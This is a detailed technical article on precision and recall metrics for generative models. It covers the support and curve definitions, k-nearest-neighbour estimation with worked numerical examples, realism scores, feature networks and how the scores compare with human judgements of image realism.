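# Precision and recall for generative models: measuring fidelity and diversity separately

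## What precision and recall mean for a generative model

A generative model produces new samples, such as images, passages of text or rows of a table, that are meant to resemble its training data. Scoring such a model is harder than scoring a classifier because no single output is the right answer, so evaluators can't count mistakes. Instead, they collect a set of real samples, such as photographs from the training data, and a set of samples generated by the model. Each set comes from a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible sample, and evaluators estimate how closely the two distributions agree.

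Precision measures a generative model's fidelity, and recall measures its diversity. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) defines fidelity as the degree to which generated samples resemble real ones, and diversity as the extent to which they cover the full variability of the real ones. Most of the work concerns images, but *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) uses the same distinction to assess text for training language models.

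Two bad models of handwritten digits show why a single score is not enough. A narrow model writes flawless 1s, 4s and 7s but never any other digit, so it has high fidelity and low diversity. Its fault is called mode dropping, the failure to produce some kinds of sample that the real data contain (a mode is a cluster of similar samples, such as all the 3s). A sloppy model attempts all ten digits, but the strokes are broken and many of the digits are hard to read, so it has high diversity and low fidelity.

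Two generative models can get the same score but have different faults. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compares two generative adversarial networks (GANs), models that learn by trying to fool a classifier that separates real from generated samples. Both were trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and both scored 49 on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the most common single score, for which lower is better. The first generated good versions of only some digits, while the second generated all the digits badly. A separate digit classifier had an average confidence of 96.7% on the first model's output and 88.6% on the second's. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) includes a pair in which the less varied model had the better FID. It scored 8.80 with clean digits from half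 the classes, while the other scored 17.06 with malformed digits from all of them.

### The support definition

Evaluators usually compare images by using a feature network, typically a pretrained image classifier, to turn each sample into a vector of numbers. Distances between these feature vectors stand in for differences that a person would notice. Evaluators rarely compare images pixel by pixel, because that distance can be large even when two images look the same. Naeem and colleagues give the example of a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel. All distances below are measured in feature space, the space of these vectors.

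The support of a distribution is the region in which it has any probability. Many papers call their estimate of it the "manifold". Write P for the distribution of real samples and Q for the distribution of generated ones. The version of the scores in common use comes from Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*:

- precision = Q(support of P), the probability that a random generated sample lies in the support of the real data;
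- recall = P(support of Q), the probability that a random real sample lies in the support of the generated data.

Nobody knows the exact support of either the real or the generated distribution, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues approximate each one by a union of balls around its samples. Swapping the real and generated sets swaps precision and recall.

The narrow model has a precision of 1 by this definition, since each of its digits could be a real one. If all ten digits are equally common, and its 1s, 4s and 7s are as varied as the real ones, its recall is 0.3. The sloppy model shows that recall doesn't measure variety alone. If it never writes a clean digit, its recall is literally zero, however varied its output, because no real digit lies in its support. In practice it has recall above zero only because the estimated support is loose and includes the gaps between samples.

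Developers can trade diversity for fidelity. A GAN turns a random input vector into an image, and truncation restricts that input so that samples look better but vary less. In StyleGAN, a face generator, a factor ψ pulls each input towards the average input. Setting ψ = 1 leaves the input unchanged, while ψ = 0 produces the average face every time. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found high precision and zero recall at ψ = 0. As they raised ψ, precision fell and recall rose. They also scored a StyleGAN setup that produced varied faces, nearly all of low quality, and found that precision dropped sharply but recall did not.

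Published scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, follow the same pattern. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28 for BigGAN-deep, an older GAN. It lists 0.83 and 0.57 for DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, which builds each image by removing noise in many steps. The two models have similar precision, but DiT-XL/2 has about twice the recall. Researchers still use these scores for new image models. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) reports precision of about 0.78 and recall between 0.62 and 0.65 for its own models.

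The names come from classification and information retrieval, but the analogy is loose. A classifier's precision is the share of the items it flags that are truly positive, and its recall is the share of the positives that it flags. Both fractions have the same numerator, the number of correctly flagged items. A generative model's precision and recall have different numerators because precision counts generated samples and recall counts real ones. There are also no labels marking samples as correct. If a model produced one perfect photograph ten thousand times, all ten thousand copies would count toward precision, but almost no real samples would count toward recall.

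### The original definition is a curve

Lucic and colleagues had already applied the two terms to generative models. They used a synthetic data set whose true shape they knew and measured how far samples lay from that shape. Sajjadi and colleagues point out that nobody can compute this distance for more complex data. Their own definition of precision and recall applies to any pair of distributions and yields a curve.

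The reason lies in what happens where the supports overlap. If P and Q have the same proportions there, two numbers describe the situation fully: the share of Q that lies in the overlap and the share of P that does. If the proportions differ, it is unclear whom to charge. A model that produces too few dogs and too many cats could be covering the dogs inadequately, which is a loss of recall, or producing surplus cats, which is a loss of precision. Sajjadi and colleagues decline to choose. They say that Q has precision α at recall β if some common distribution μ allows both decompositions:

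P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P

Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

Here ν_P is the part of the real data that the model misses, and ν_Q is the noise that it adds. Different choices of μ give different pairs (α, β), and the best attainable pairs form the curve. Searching over every possible μ would be hopeless, but for distributions over a finite list of outcomes x they prove that two sums give the same curve:

precision(λ) = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x))

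recall(λ) = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ)

The parameter λ ranges from zero to infinity and sets the ratio of precision to recall, since the first sum is always λ times the second. When λ is large enough, λP exceeds Q wherever P is not zero, so the first sum counts all the generated probability that falls in the support of P, and precision reaches its maximum. A small enough λ maximizes recall in the same way.

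Suppose the real data are half cats and half dogs, and the model produces 90% cats and 10% dogs, all perfectly drawn. Then P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1). P and Q have the same support, so support precision and support recall are both 1, as they would be for a flawless model. At λ = 1 the curve gives min(0.5, 0.9) + min(0.5, 0.1) = 0.6 for both scores. The common part has five cats for every dog. The rest of P is all dogs, and the rest of Q is all cats.

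| λ | precision(λ) | recall(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.8 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Recall is at most 0.56 when precision is 1.00, and precision is at most 0.20 when recall is 1.00. The two-number version reports the 1.00 from the top row and the 1.00 from the bottom row but omits that they never occur together. Sajjadi and colleagues prove that, in general, the highest precision on the curve equals Q(support of P) and the highest recall equals P(support of Q), so the support scores are the curve's two ends. At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much probability two distributions do not share.

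When recall is on the horizontal axis, the shape of the curve shows which fault the model has. Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020) distinguish three cases in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*. Mode dropping leaves a horizontal gap, because recall stops short of 1. Mode invention, where the model produces a kind of sample that the real data lack, leaves a vertical gap. Re-weighting, as with the cats and dogs, leaves no gap at either end, but the curve sags in between. The support scores detect the first two faults but not re-weighting.

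The curve here describes a single fixed model, but two other kinds of plot look similar. One is a classifier's precision-recall curve, which comes from moving a threshold, so each point is a different classifier. Siry and colleagues warn that the curve here is not the ordinary precision-recall curve of a classifier that separates real from generated samples. The other kind, common in current papers, compares settings of a model and contains no λ. For example, *Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching* (2026) plots "Precision–Recall curves" in which each point gives one precision score and one recall score for 10,000 images generated at a different guidance setting, which controls how closely the output follows the requested class.

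### Why the two-number version prevailed

To draw the curve from samples, Sajjadi and colleagues pooled the real and generated feature vectors and sorted them into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. They used the share of real samples that fell in each cluster in place of P, and the share of generated samples in place of Q. Because k-means starts from random positions, they averaged the curves from several runs. They summarised the curve by its highest F₈ and highest F₁/₈, which are weighted averages of precision and recall. F₈ favours recall, and F₁/₈ favours precision.

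The method passed a sensible first test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The first five classes served as the real data and the first q classes as the generated data. FID was similar for q = 4 and q = 6, but the curves differed. They showed a loss of recall at q = 4, where a class was missing, and a loss of precision at q = 6, where there was an extra class.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues nonetheless abandoned the curve a year later, partly because it gives a continuum of values and leaves unclear which to report. Naeem and colleagues add that k-means depends on its starting positions. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' more serious objection came from experiments with four StyleGAN setups. The clustering method scored three as essentially perfect, including the one with broken faces, and gave the lowest precision to the heavily truncated setup, which had the best faces. As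 they gradually relaxed the truncation, the method's precision and recall rose together. They suspected that truncation packs many generated images into a small region, where they form clusters that contain no real images. The support definition avoids this problem because it estimates the two supports separately and ignores how densely samples fill them. They judged it sufficient for distinguishing sample quality from coverage.

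The near-perfect rating of broken faces is a real failure, and others have confirmed that clustering makes models score too high. Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*, prove that, apart from small-sample noise, sorting data into bins can only make the curve look better than the true one. Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, built two sets of 80 ImageNet classes each and varied the share of classes they had in common. With 20 clusters, unrelated classes landed in the same cluster, and the curves were far too high. More clusters did not always help. For a real set of faces about 60% female and a "generated" set entirely female, the true curve drops sharply at a recall of 0.6, and no number of clusters reproduced the drop.

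The truncated setup's low precision has two causes. First, F₁/₈ favours precision but still gives recall some weight, so a model with perfect precision at a recall of 0.01, and no better point on its curve, scores only about 0.40. Second, the curve compares densities, so it penalises a model that puts most of its probability where the real data have little, even if each sample is flawless. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues disagreed with this meaning of precision and wanted a score that would not penalise such a model.

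### The case for the curve

The curve's defenders first replaced the clustering. Simon and colleagues extended the definition to arbitrary distributions, continuous ones included, and showed that each point on the curve is a combination of two error rates. Take a classifier that guesses whether a sample is real or generated. Then precision(λ) is the smallest achievable value of

λ × (share of real samples taken for generated) + (share of generated samples taken for real).

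In the cats and dogs example at λ = 1, the best classifier labels every cat as generated and every dog as real. It misclassifies half of the real samples and a tenth of the generated ones, and these error rates again sum to 0.6. Any worse classifier gives a larger sum, so apart from sampling noise, a trained classifier can only overestimate the true value.

Using a classifier to estimate the curves has a weakness. Sajjadi and colleagues had already objected to classifier-based scores because a classifier may detect a barely visible artefact and so give the better model a worse score. Simon and colleagues accept that raw images would give useless curves for this reason, so they also use feature vectors. Even so, when they tested BigGAN on ImageNet, a simple linear classifier easily separated real from generated images, while the clustering method rated them as similar. They did not explain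 the discrepancy.

Djolonga and colleagues object that the two-number version treats all regions with any probability as equal, and they draw two very different distributions that would score almost perfectly on both numbers. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) develops this objection with Gaussians, the bell-shaped distributions that many papers use as a test case. A Gaussian has some probability everywhere, so the true two-number scores for any pair are both 1, however far apart they are. The curve does change with distance, and for two Gaussians of unit width it passes through about (0.62, 0.62) at λ = 1 when the centres are one unit apart, and through about (0.13, 0.13) when they are three apart. Published tests do show the two-number scores falling as the Gaussians separate, and the scores' developers count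 this as success. Sykes and colleagues reply that two faults are cancelling out, since the true quantity is uninformative and the estimate of it is inaccurate. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it matters less to someone who needs only a usable ranking of models and may be content with an estimate that is more informative than the true value.

Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, give a more extreme example, in which the real data is white noise and the model always produces the same picture of a dog. White noise gives some probability to every region of image space, so the dog lies in its support, and support precision is 1 even though a dog looks nothing like noise. They revise the definition to count only regions to which both distributions give probability, and precision falls to 0. But if the model adds even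 a tiny amount of random noise to the dog, the revised precision returns to 1. They conclude that the ends of the precision-recall curve are the wrong thing to estimate.

The same reasoning applies to truncation. At ψ = 0, StyleGAN produces a single image. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues expected high precision there, but the 2025 paper holds that the correct value is 0, because a single point has zero probability under a continuous distribution of faces. High precision is the right result if the metric is meant to measure whether the images look real, and 0 is right if it is meant to measure whether the model has learned the distribution.

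### What recent work proves about estimating the curve

Training a neural network for each point of the curve takes a lot of computation, so Sykes and colleagues (2025) use a simpler classifier, which classifies a sample by counting how many of its k nearest neighbours are real and how many are generated. They prove that the expected value of the resulting precision converges to the true value at every λ under two conditions. The classifier must be built from one set of samples and its errors measured on a separate set, and k must grow with the number of samples N, but slowly enough that k/N shrinks to zero. They set k to the square root of N. The usual practice of fixing k at 3 or 5 and reusing the same samples meets neither condition.

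Convergence may be very slow. Sykes and colleagues study a related estimator that smooths both sets of samples with a kernel of fixed width. For distributions with smooth densities and thin tails, they bound its expected error by a constant times (λ + 1)/N^(1/(2+d)), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. With d = 64, halving that bound takes 2⁶⁶ times as many samples, and Inception-v3 vectors have 2,048 dimensions. This is a worst-case upper bound, and they have no matching lower bound yet, so a better estimator may exist. The bound also applies only to an idealised version of the estimator. For the version that one can run, they bound only the systematic part of the error.

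Their experiments support the concern about dimensions. They fitted Gaussians to feature vectors of real and StyleGAN faces so that they could compute the true curve, then measured the overlap between the regions under the true and estimated curves, where 1 is a perfect match. The nearest-neighbour classifier scored around 0.9 with two dimensions and 0.3 with fifty. The ranking of the methods also changed with the data. On mixtures of Gaussians in 64 dimensions, the nearest-neighbour curve followed the true curve closely, while a curve built from the balls of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues missed the re-weighting. On mixtures fitted to StyleGAN features, the ball-based curve kept a reasonable overlap as dimensions increased, while the overlap for the nearest-neighbour curve fell towards zero. The 2024 paper had preferred the nearest-neighbour family, but the 2025 paper does not favour either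 method.

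## Computing the scores with nearest-neighbour balls

To estimate a support from samples, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues assume that the space close to a sample also belongs to it, and they let the spacing of the samples decide what counts as close. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of real and generated samples and run them all through the feature network to get their feature vectors.
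2. For each real vector, measure the Euclidean (straight-line) distance to every other real vector and record the distance to the k-th nearest. Do the same within the generated set.
3. Draw a ball around each vector, with the recorded distance as its radius. The real balls together form the estimated support of the real data, and the generated balls form that of the model.
4. Check whether each generated vector lies in at least one real ball, and whether each real vector lies in at least one generated ball.
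5. Precision is the share of generated vectors that pass, and recall is the share of real vectors that pass.

The balls are smaller where samples are closer together. A single fixed radius would either leave gaps in sparse regions or extend far outside dense ones.

To write this as formulas, let Φ_r be the set of real feature vectors and Φ_g the set of generated ones. Let r_k(x, Φ) be the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour in Φ, not counting x itself. The membership function is

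f(y, Φ) = 1 if ‖y − x‖ ≤ r_k(x, Φ) for at least one x in Φ, and 0 otherwise,

and the two scores are its averages:

precision = (1/|Φ_g|) Σ f(y, Φ_r), summed over all y in Φ_g

recall = (1/|Φ_r|) Σ f(x, Φ_g), summed over all x in Φ_r

Each ball's radius is computed for the sample at its centre, not for the sample being tested. A real sample can therefore lie inside a generated sample's ball while that generated sample lies outside the real sample's ball. The formulas are not specific to images, and *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same function to measurements of gene activity in cells.

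### A worked example on a line

Suppose each sample is a single number and k = 1, so each radius is the distance to the nearest neighbour in the same set. The real samples are 0, 1, 3 and 7, and the generated samples are 0.5, 2.5, 9 and 12.

| Sample | Radius | Ball | Inside a ball of the other set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | yes |
| Real 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | yes |
| Real 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 | yes |
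| Real 7 | 4 | 3 to 11 | yes |
| Generated 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 to 2.5 | yes |
| Generated 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 to 4.5 | yes |
| Generated 9 | 3 | 6 to 12 | yes |
| Generated 12 | 3 | 9 to 15 | no |

Three of the four generated samples lie in a real ball, so precision is 3/4. All four real samples lie in a generated ball, so recall is 4/4.

The generated sample at 9 counts as realistic only because of the real sample at 7, whose nearest real neighbour is at 3. Its radius is therefore 4, and its ball reaches up to 11. If the evaluator removes 7 from the real set, the other three radii stay the same, but the estimated support now ends at 5. The sample at 9 falls outside it, so precision drops to 2/4 although the model has not changed. Recall stays at 3/3. The most isolated real sample has the largest ball, so the estimated support extends furthest around a sample where the real data are sparsest.

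The example also shows how coarse the test is. The generated sample at 2.5 is half a unit from the nearest real sample, and the one at 9 is two units away, yet both add the same amount to precision.

### Duplicates and unequal sets

The second step must exclude each sample's distance to itself, which is zero. The pseudocode of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues does this by taking the (k + 1)-th smallest distance in the set. Taking the k-th smallest instead gives the result for k − 1.

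This correction doesn't remove duplicates. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 real ImageNet photographs in place of a model's output. They replaced more and more of the photographs with exact copies of others, keeping the total at 50,000. With k = 3, recall was 0.713 when all the images were different and 0.492 when 20,000 of them were different. With 10,000 different images, each present five times, recall was exactly 0, because every image's third-nearest neighbour was a copy at distance zero and its ball therefore had no volume. Precision hardly changed, because it depends on the balls around the reference images. Recall should fall when a set contains copies, but zero is far too low for a set that still held 10,000 different photographs from all 1,000 classes.

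Requiring equal numbers of real and generated samples prevents a trivial model from getting near-perfect scores. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a model that outputs only the two training samples that are farthest apart. Both are real, so precision is 1. With k = 1, the radius of each ball is the distance between them, and no training sample can be farther than that from either one. Both balls therefore contain the whole training set, and recall is very likely to be 1 on new real data too. If the model had to produce 50,000 samples, they would all be copies of the same two, the radii would shrink to zero, and recall would collapse.

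### The original settings and the cost

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues represented each image by the 4,096 numbers output by the second fully connected layer of VGG-16, a pretrained image classifier. This layer is near the end of the network. They also tried features from the earlier convolutional layers, which other researchers had used to measure how similar two images look. Those features worked considerably worse, presumably because they depend more on where things are in an image, and even a large set of photographs rarely contains two with nearly the same layout.

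Kynkäänniemi and colleagues set k = 3 as a compromise, since a larger k makes the balls bigger, which leaves fewer gaps in the support but also takes in more space outside it. They used 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images because researchers already computed FID with 50,000 samples. Current ImageNet papers often use unequal numbers, and Vashist and colleagues describe a reference set of 10,000 real images as the standard protocol.

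Most of the computation goes into the distances between samples. With 50,000 samples in each set, there are 2.5 billion pairs within the real set, and the same number within the generated set and between the two sets. Each pair within a set appears twice, so a program can halve the work there. A full table of 2.5 billion distances takes 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. An adapted copy of NVIDIA's *k-NN precision and recall* (2019), the code for the method, doesn't store the full table. It computes the distances in batches and keeps only the radii. It also compares squared distances, which avoids computing square roots and doesn't change the result of any membership test.

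In 2019 the whole calculation took about 8 minutes on one V100 graphics processor. FID took about 4 minutes, and generating the 50,000 faces with StyleGAN took 14. Faster hardware has since made the calculation time minor for sets of ordinary size. Vashist and colleagues timed both metrics on a newer processor, excluding feature extraction. With 10,000 samples in each set, precision and recall took 1.7 seconds and FID took 8.4. With 100,000 in each, precision and recall took 52 seconds and FID took 26. The order reverses because precision and recall compare pairs of samples, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. FID needs only a mean and a covariance from each set, and the time to compute those grows in proportion to the number of samples.

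An evaluator comparing many models can compute the balls around the real samples once and reuse them for every precision score. Recall needs new balls for each model, around its generated samples. *CADMA* (2026) criticises recall for this and for its sensitivity to stray generated samples.

### The test on ten Gaussians

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues checked the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They adapted a design that Sajjadi and colleagues had used with classes of images, replacing the classes with ten Gaussian clusters in a plane. The real data filled five of the clusters. The simulated generator sampled from the same Gaussians, covering one cluster, then two, and so on up to all ten. Each set had 20,000 samples, and k was 3.

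The scores matched the expected values in every case. When the generator covered five clusters or fewer, precision was perfect and recall equalled the fraction of the real clusters covered, such as 0.4 for two of the five. When it covered more than five, recall was perfect and precision equalled the fraction of its clusters that were real, such as 0.5 when it covered all ten.

This was an easy case. The older clustering method also passed, apart from small errors from k-means, so the test can reveal a badly broken metric but gives no reason to prefer the new one. With thousands of samples per cluster in only two dimensions, the balls are tiny and barely extend beyond their own cluster. The generator also either reproduces a cluster perfectly or misses it entirely, whereas a real model may produce a blurred or incomplete version. Even the "correct" scores depend on treating each Gaussian as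 a separate region, since the true support scores for Gaussians are always 1.

A similar test on photographs gave much less tidy results. Vashist and colleagues compared 10,000 real ImageNet images from all 1,000 classes with 50,000 others from fewer and fewer classes, using Inception-v3 features and k = 3.

| Classes kept | Share of classes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.757 | 0.711 |
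| 500 | 50% | 0.754 | 0.558 |
| 250 | 25% | 0.748 | 0.454 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.752 | 0.362 |

Precision stayed flat and recall fell, as they should when classes are missing. But the values no longer match the share of classes. Removing 90% of the classes only halved recall, and with every class present, genuine photographs scored well below 1 on both measures. Recall probably fell slowly because the balls around the remaining images also contain images from the missing classes. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for almost a hundred breeds of dog, and a ball around a photograph of one breed may well contain photographs of another.

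With few samples, recall can rise when it should fall. *M3-Score* (2026) describes a test with 500 real radiology images and k = 5, in which the evaluators removed generated images at random. After they had removed 80% of the images, recall had risen from 0.086 to 0.308 at one layer of the network, and it rose at all the other layers they tried. This happens because the remaining samples are farther apart, which makes their balls wider.

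### The realism score for a single sample

Precision is an average of yes-or-no answers, so it can't rank individual images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore define a realism score R for a single generated sample y. For each real sample x, they divide the radius of its ball by the distance from x to y, and they take the largest of these ratios:

R(y) = max over x in Φ_r of r_k(x, Φ_r) / ‖y − x‖

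R is at least 1 exactly when y lies inside some real ball, so it agrees with the membership function. It rises without limit as y approaches the centre of a ball, and an exact copy of a real sample in the set has an infinite score.

In this form, the score is very unreliable in sparse regions, where the balls are large. In the example on the line, a generated sample at 1.1 is 0.1 away from the real sample at 1 and scores 1/0.1 = 10. A generated sample at 7.1 is just as close to the real sample at 7 but scores 4/0.1 = 40, only because 7 is isolated. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argue that such cases do little harm to precision, since few generated samples land in sparse regions and each one is a small part of the average. When the score is for a single image, no averaging reduces the error.

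To fix this, they discard the half of the real balls with the largest radii and take the maximum over the rest. For the four real samples on the line, this leaves only the balls around 0 and 1.

| Generated sample | R with all balls | R with the smaller half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.09 |

With all the balls, the sample at 9 has the same realism score as the one at 0.5, which sits between two real samples. Discarding the larger half of the balls removes the tie and lowers the score at 9 to far below 1. But the score at 2.5 also falls below 1, although that sample is only half a unit from a real one. After pruning, a sample that scores 1 or more still lies in the estimated support, but one that scores lower may lie there too. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues accept this and call the pruned estimate overconservative. They prune only for the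 realism score and keep every ball when they compute precision and recall.

The pruned score agrees with visual inspection at the extremes. Among 1,000 BigGAN images per class, the highest-scoring images showed a clear object of the right kind, while the object in the lowest-scoring images was often distorted beyond recognition. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also used the score to study the images between two good StyleGAN faces. They took 500,000 pairs of inputs whose images both scored at least 1 and moved gradually from one input to the other. They counted a path as bad if more than a quarter of its images scored below 0.9, and only 2.4% of paths were bad.

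The evidence is weaker for unusual images. Low-scoring StyleGAN faces often had hats, microphones or something covering part of the face, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suggest that the generator draws such things badly. The low scores could also come from the pruning, which discards the largest balls. *Rarity Score* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found that the real images farthest from their neighbours are distinctive, while those with the closest neighbours are typical. The pruning therefore removes the unusual real faces, and a well-drawn face in an odd hat may score low merely because it is rare and no similar real face is left to compare it with.

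Han and colleagues score a sample's rarity separately, as the radius of the smallest real ball that contains it. Samples outside every real ball get no score. On the line, the samples at 0.5 and 2.5 have rarities of 1 and 2, and the one at 9 has the highest, 4. This ranking is useful only if the sample at 9 is good but uncommon, and being inside the oversized ball around 7 doesn't show that it is.

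The adapted copy of NVIDIA's code leaves pruning off by default when computing realism scores. It also computes the ratio from squared distances, so it returns the square of the paper's R. Squaring doesn't change the ranking or the threshold of 1, but a cut-off of 0.9 in the paper corresponds to 0.81 in the code.

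## Choosing the feature network, and whether the scores match human judgement

Every step of the ball calculation compares distances, so the scores depend on what those distances measure. Raw pixels are a poor basis for them. If a row of six pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1), shifting the pattern by one pixel changes all six values. The shifted row is then √6 ≈ 2.45 from the original, the largest distance possible, while a plain grey row (0.5) is only √1.5 ≈ 1.22 from either. Precision computed on raw pixels would therefore favour a blurry image over a sharp copy that is slightly shifted.

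A feature network avoids this because its late layers largely ignore position. A classifier that names the animal in a photograph should give the same answer wherever the animal appears in the frame. Two photographs of similar dogs have similar vectors, even though few of their pixels match. But the features mainly keep information that was useful in training, so the scores can't reflect faults that the features don't capture.

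### What three networks respond to

| Network | Training images | Training task | What the features emphasise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs | Name the class, out of 1,000 | Cues that separate the classes |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Name the class, out of 1,000 | The object behind the predicted class |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 142 million images from many sources | Match the features of two views of one image, without labels | The whole scene as well as its main objects |

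The last column is based mostly on heatmaps by Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They added single images to a large set and traced which parts of each image most influenced the Fréchet distance, the calculation behind FID, which works with any network's features. With Inception-v3, the influential parts of a portrait were usually outside the face, and the influential part of a bedroom was a single object. Inception-v3 has no class for faces, so it responds to whatever resembles one of its 1,000 classes. Even on ImageNet photographs, it didn't respond to the whole image. DINOv2 usually responded to both the structure of the whole image and the important objects in it. CLIP, which is trained to match images with their captions, responded mostly to a few main things, such as lips, eyes and beds.

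Stein and colleagues found the same narrow focus in ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on more images and classes, as in Inception-v3. VGG-16 probably shares this focus, though they did not test it. A comparison with human judgement is a stronger test than the heatmaps, which are a few examples judged by eye and concern the Fréchet distance rather than precision.

### The human study of 2023

Stein and colleagues ran the largest such comparison at the time. They generated images with 41 models trained on four datasets: 13 on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ (portraits) and 8 on LSUN-Bedroom. They collected 207,000 responses from 1,036 paid participants, with at least 25 for each model.

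Each participant judged the output of one model. After 40 practice images, they saw 100 real and 100 generated images in random order, one at a time, and answered "real" or "fake" with no time limit. They knew that half of the images were real, and they saw the correct answer after each response. A model's human error rate is the share of the 200 images that participants classified wrongly. A rate of 0.5 means they did no better than guessing.

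The study then compared these rates with 17 automatic scores, using several feature networks. On the three datasets of larger images, no common score computed from Inception-v3 features correlated strongly with the error rate. With DINOv2 features, the Fréchet distance tracked people's judgements, but precision did not do so consistently. The next table gives DINOv2 precision (k = 5, 10,000 samples) for the models that fooled people least and most often, with human error rates in brackets.

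| Dataset | Least convincing model | Precision | Most convincing model | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RESFLOW (0.09) | 0.87 | LSGM-ODE (0.44) | 0.74 |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL (0.15) | 0.82 | DiT-XL/2, strong guidance (0.33) | 0.99 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | Projected-GAN (0.14) | 0.80 | ADM-dropout (0.39) | 0.85 |
| FFHQ | Efficient-vdVAE (0.09) | 0.86 | StyleNAT (0.30) | 0.79 |

On CIFAR-10 and FFHQ, the model with the least convincing images had the highest precision. On CIFAR-10, people identified RESFLOW's images as fake more than 90% of the time, yet its precision nearly equalled the 0.88 of real photographs from the test set.

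A single oversized ball doesn't explain this. The study also reports density, which is the average number of real balls containing each generated sample, divided by k. RESFLOW's density of 1.91 means that its average image lay inside nine or ten real balls, compared with five for the average test photograph. Its recall was only 0.01, so the images were apparently crowded into a small region where many real balls overlap. This may be a case of hubness, where a few points in high-dimensional data tend to be near neighbours of very many others.

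The failure is worst for poor models. Across all 13 CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between DINOv2 precision and the error rate is −0.71. Without the five weakest models, it is about +0.85 among the remaining eight, which all have error rates above 0.3, though their precision only ranges from 0.68 to 0.75. Precision may therefore still rank good models sensibly, but a high value doesn't show that a model is good. On FFHQ, precision doesn't rank models usefully, since leaving out Efficient-vdVAE only raises the correlation from −0.08 to about 0.17.

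Stein and colleagues used the real photographs to check whether participants had mistaken unusual images for fake ones, which would have penalised varied models. On ImageNet and FFHQ, people were no more likely to call a rare photograph fake than a common one. On the other two datasets, rarity correlated slightly with being called fake, which the researchers traced to low-quality pictures and computer-generated scenes among the "real" images. The study covered only natural images and measured only realism, so it can't show whether recall agrees with people's sense of variety.

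### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) reports how scores correlate with the same human error rates. A good score should correlate positively, except for the Fréchet distance (FD), which should correlate negatively because lower is better.

| Dataset | FD, Inception-v3 | FD, DINOv2 | Precision, Inception-v3 | Precision, DINOv2 | Recall, DINOv2 |
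|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.71 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.37 | −0.76 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | −0.15 | −0.93 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| FFHQ | −0.61 | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.08 | 0.34 |

Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 raises precision's correlation with human judgement from 0.17 to 0.74 on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it turns a strong positive correlation into a negative one. The estimates are also imprecise. With eight bedroom models, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a correlation of 0.49 could be due to chance.

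Recall tracked realism better than precision did on three of the four datasets, so Stein and colleagues conclude that recall doesn't measure diversity alone. The correlation by itself is weak evidence, since a better model may produce images that are both more realistic and more varied. But the conclusion fits the definition of recall, which counts varied output only where it overlaps with the real data. The estimate of recall is less strict than the definition. Naeem and colleagues found that distorted, atypical images can raise it, because the large balls around them contain real images.

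Ristori and colleagues also question DINOv2 itself, because its training teaches it to ignore small irregularities that don't change the content, and a generator's faults are often small irregularities, such as odd textures. The researchers instead train a separate classifier for each generator to tell its images from real ones, and combine the classifier's accuracy with a measure of which pixels it relies on. Their score, which is lower for more realistic images, had a correlation of −0.90 with human error on FFHQ, compared with −0.50 for DINOv2's Fréchet distance. However, it did slightly worse than DINOv2 on ImageNet, with −0.69 against −0.76, and it does not measure diversity separately.

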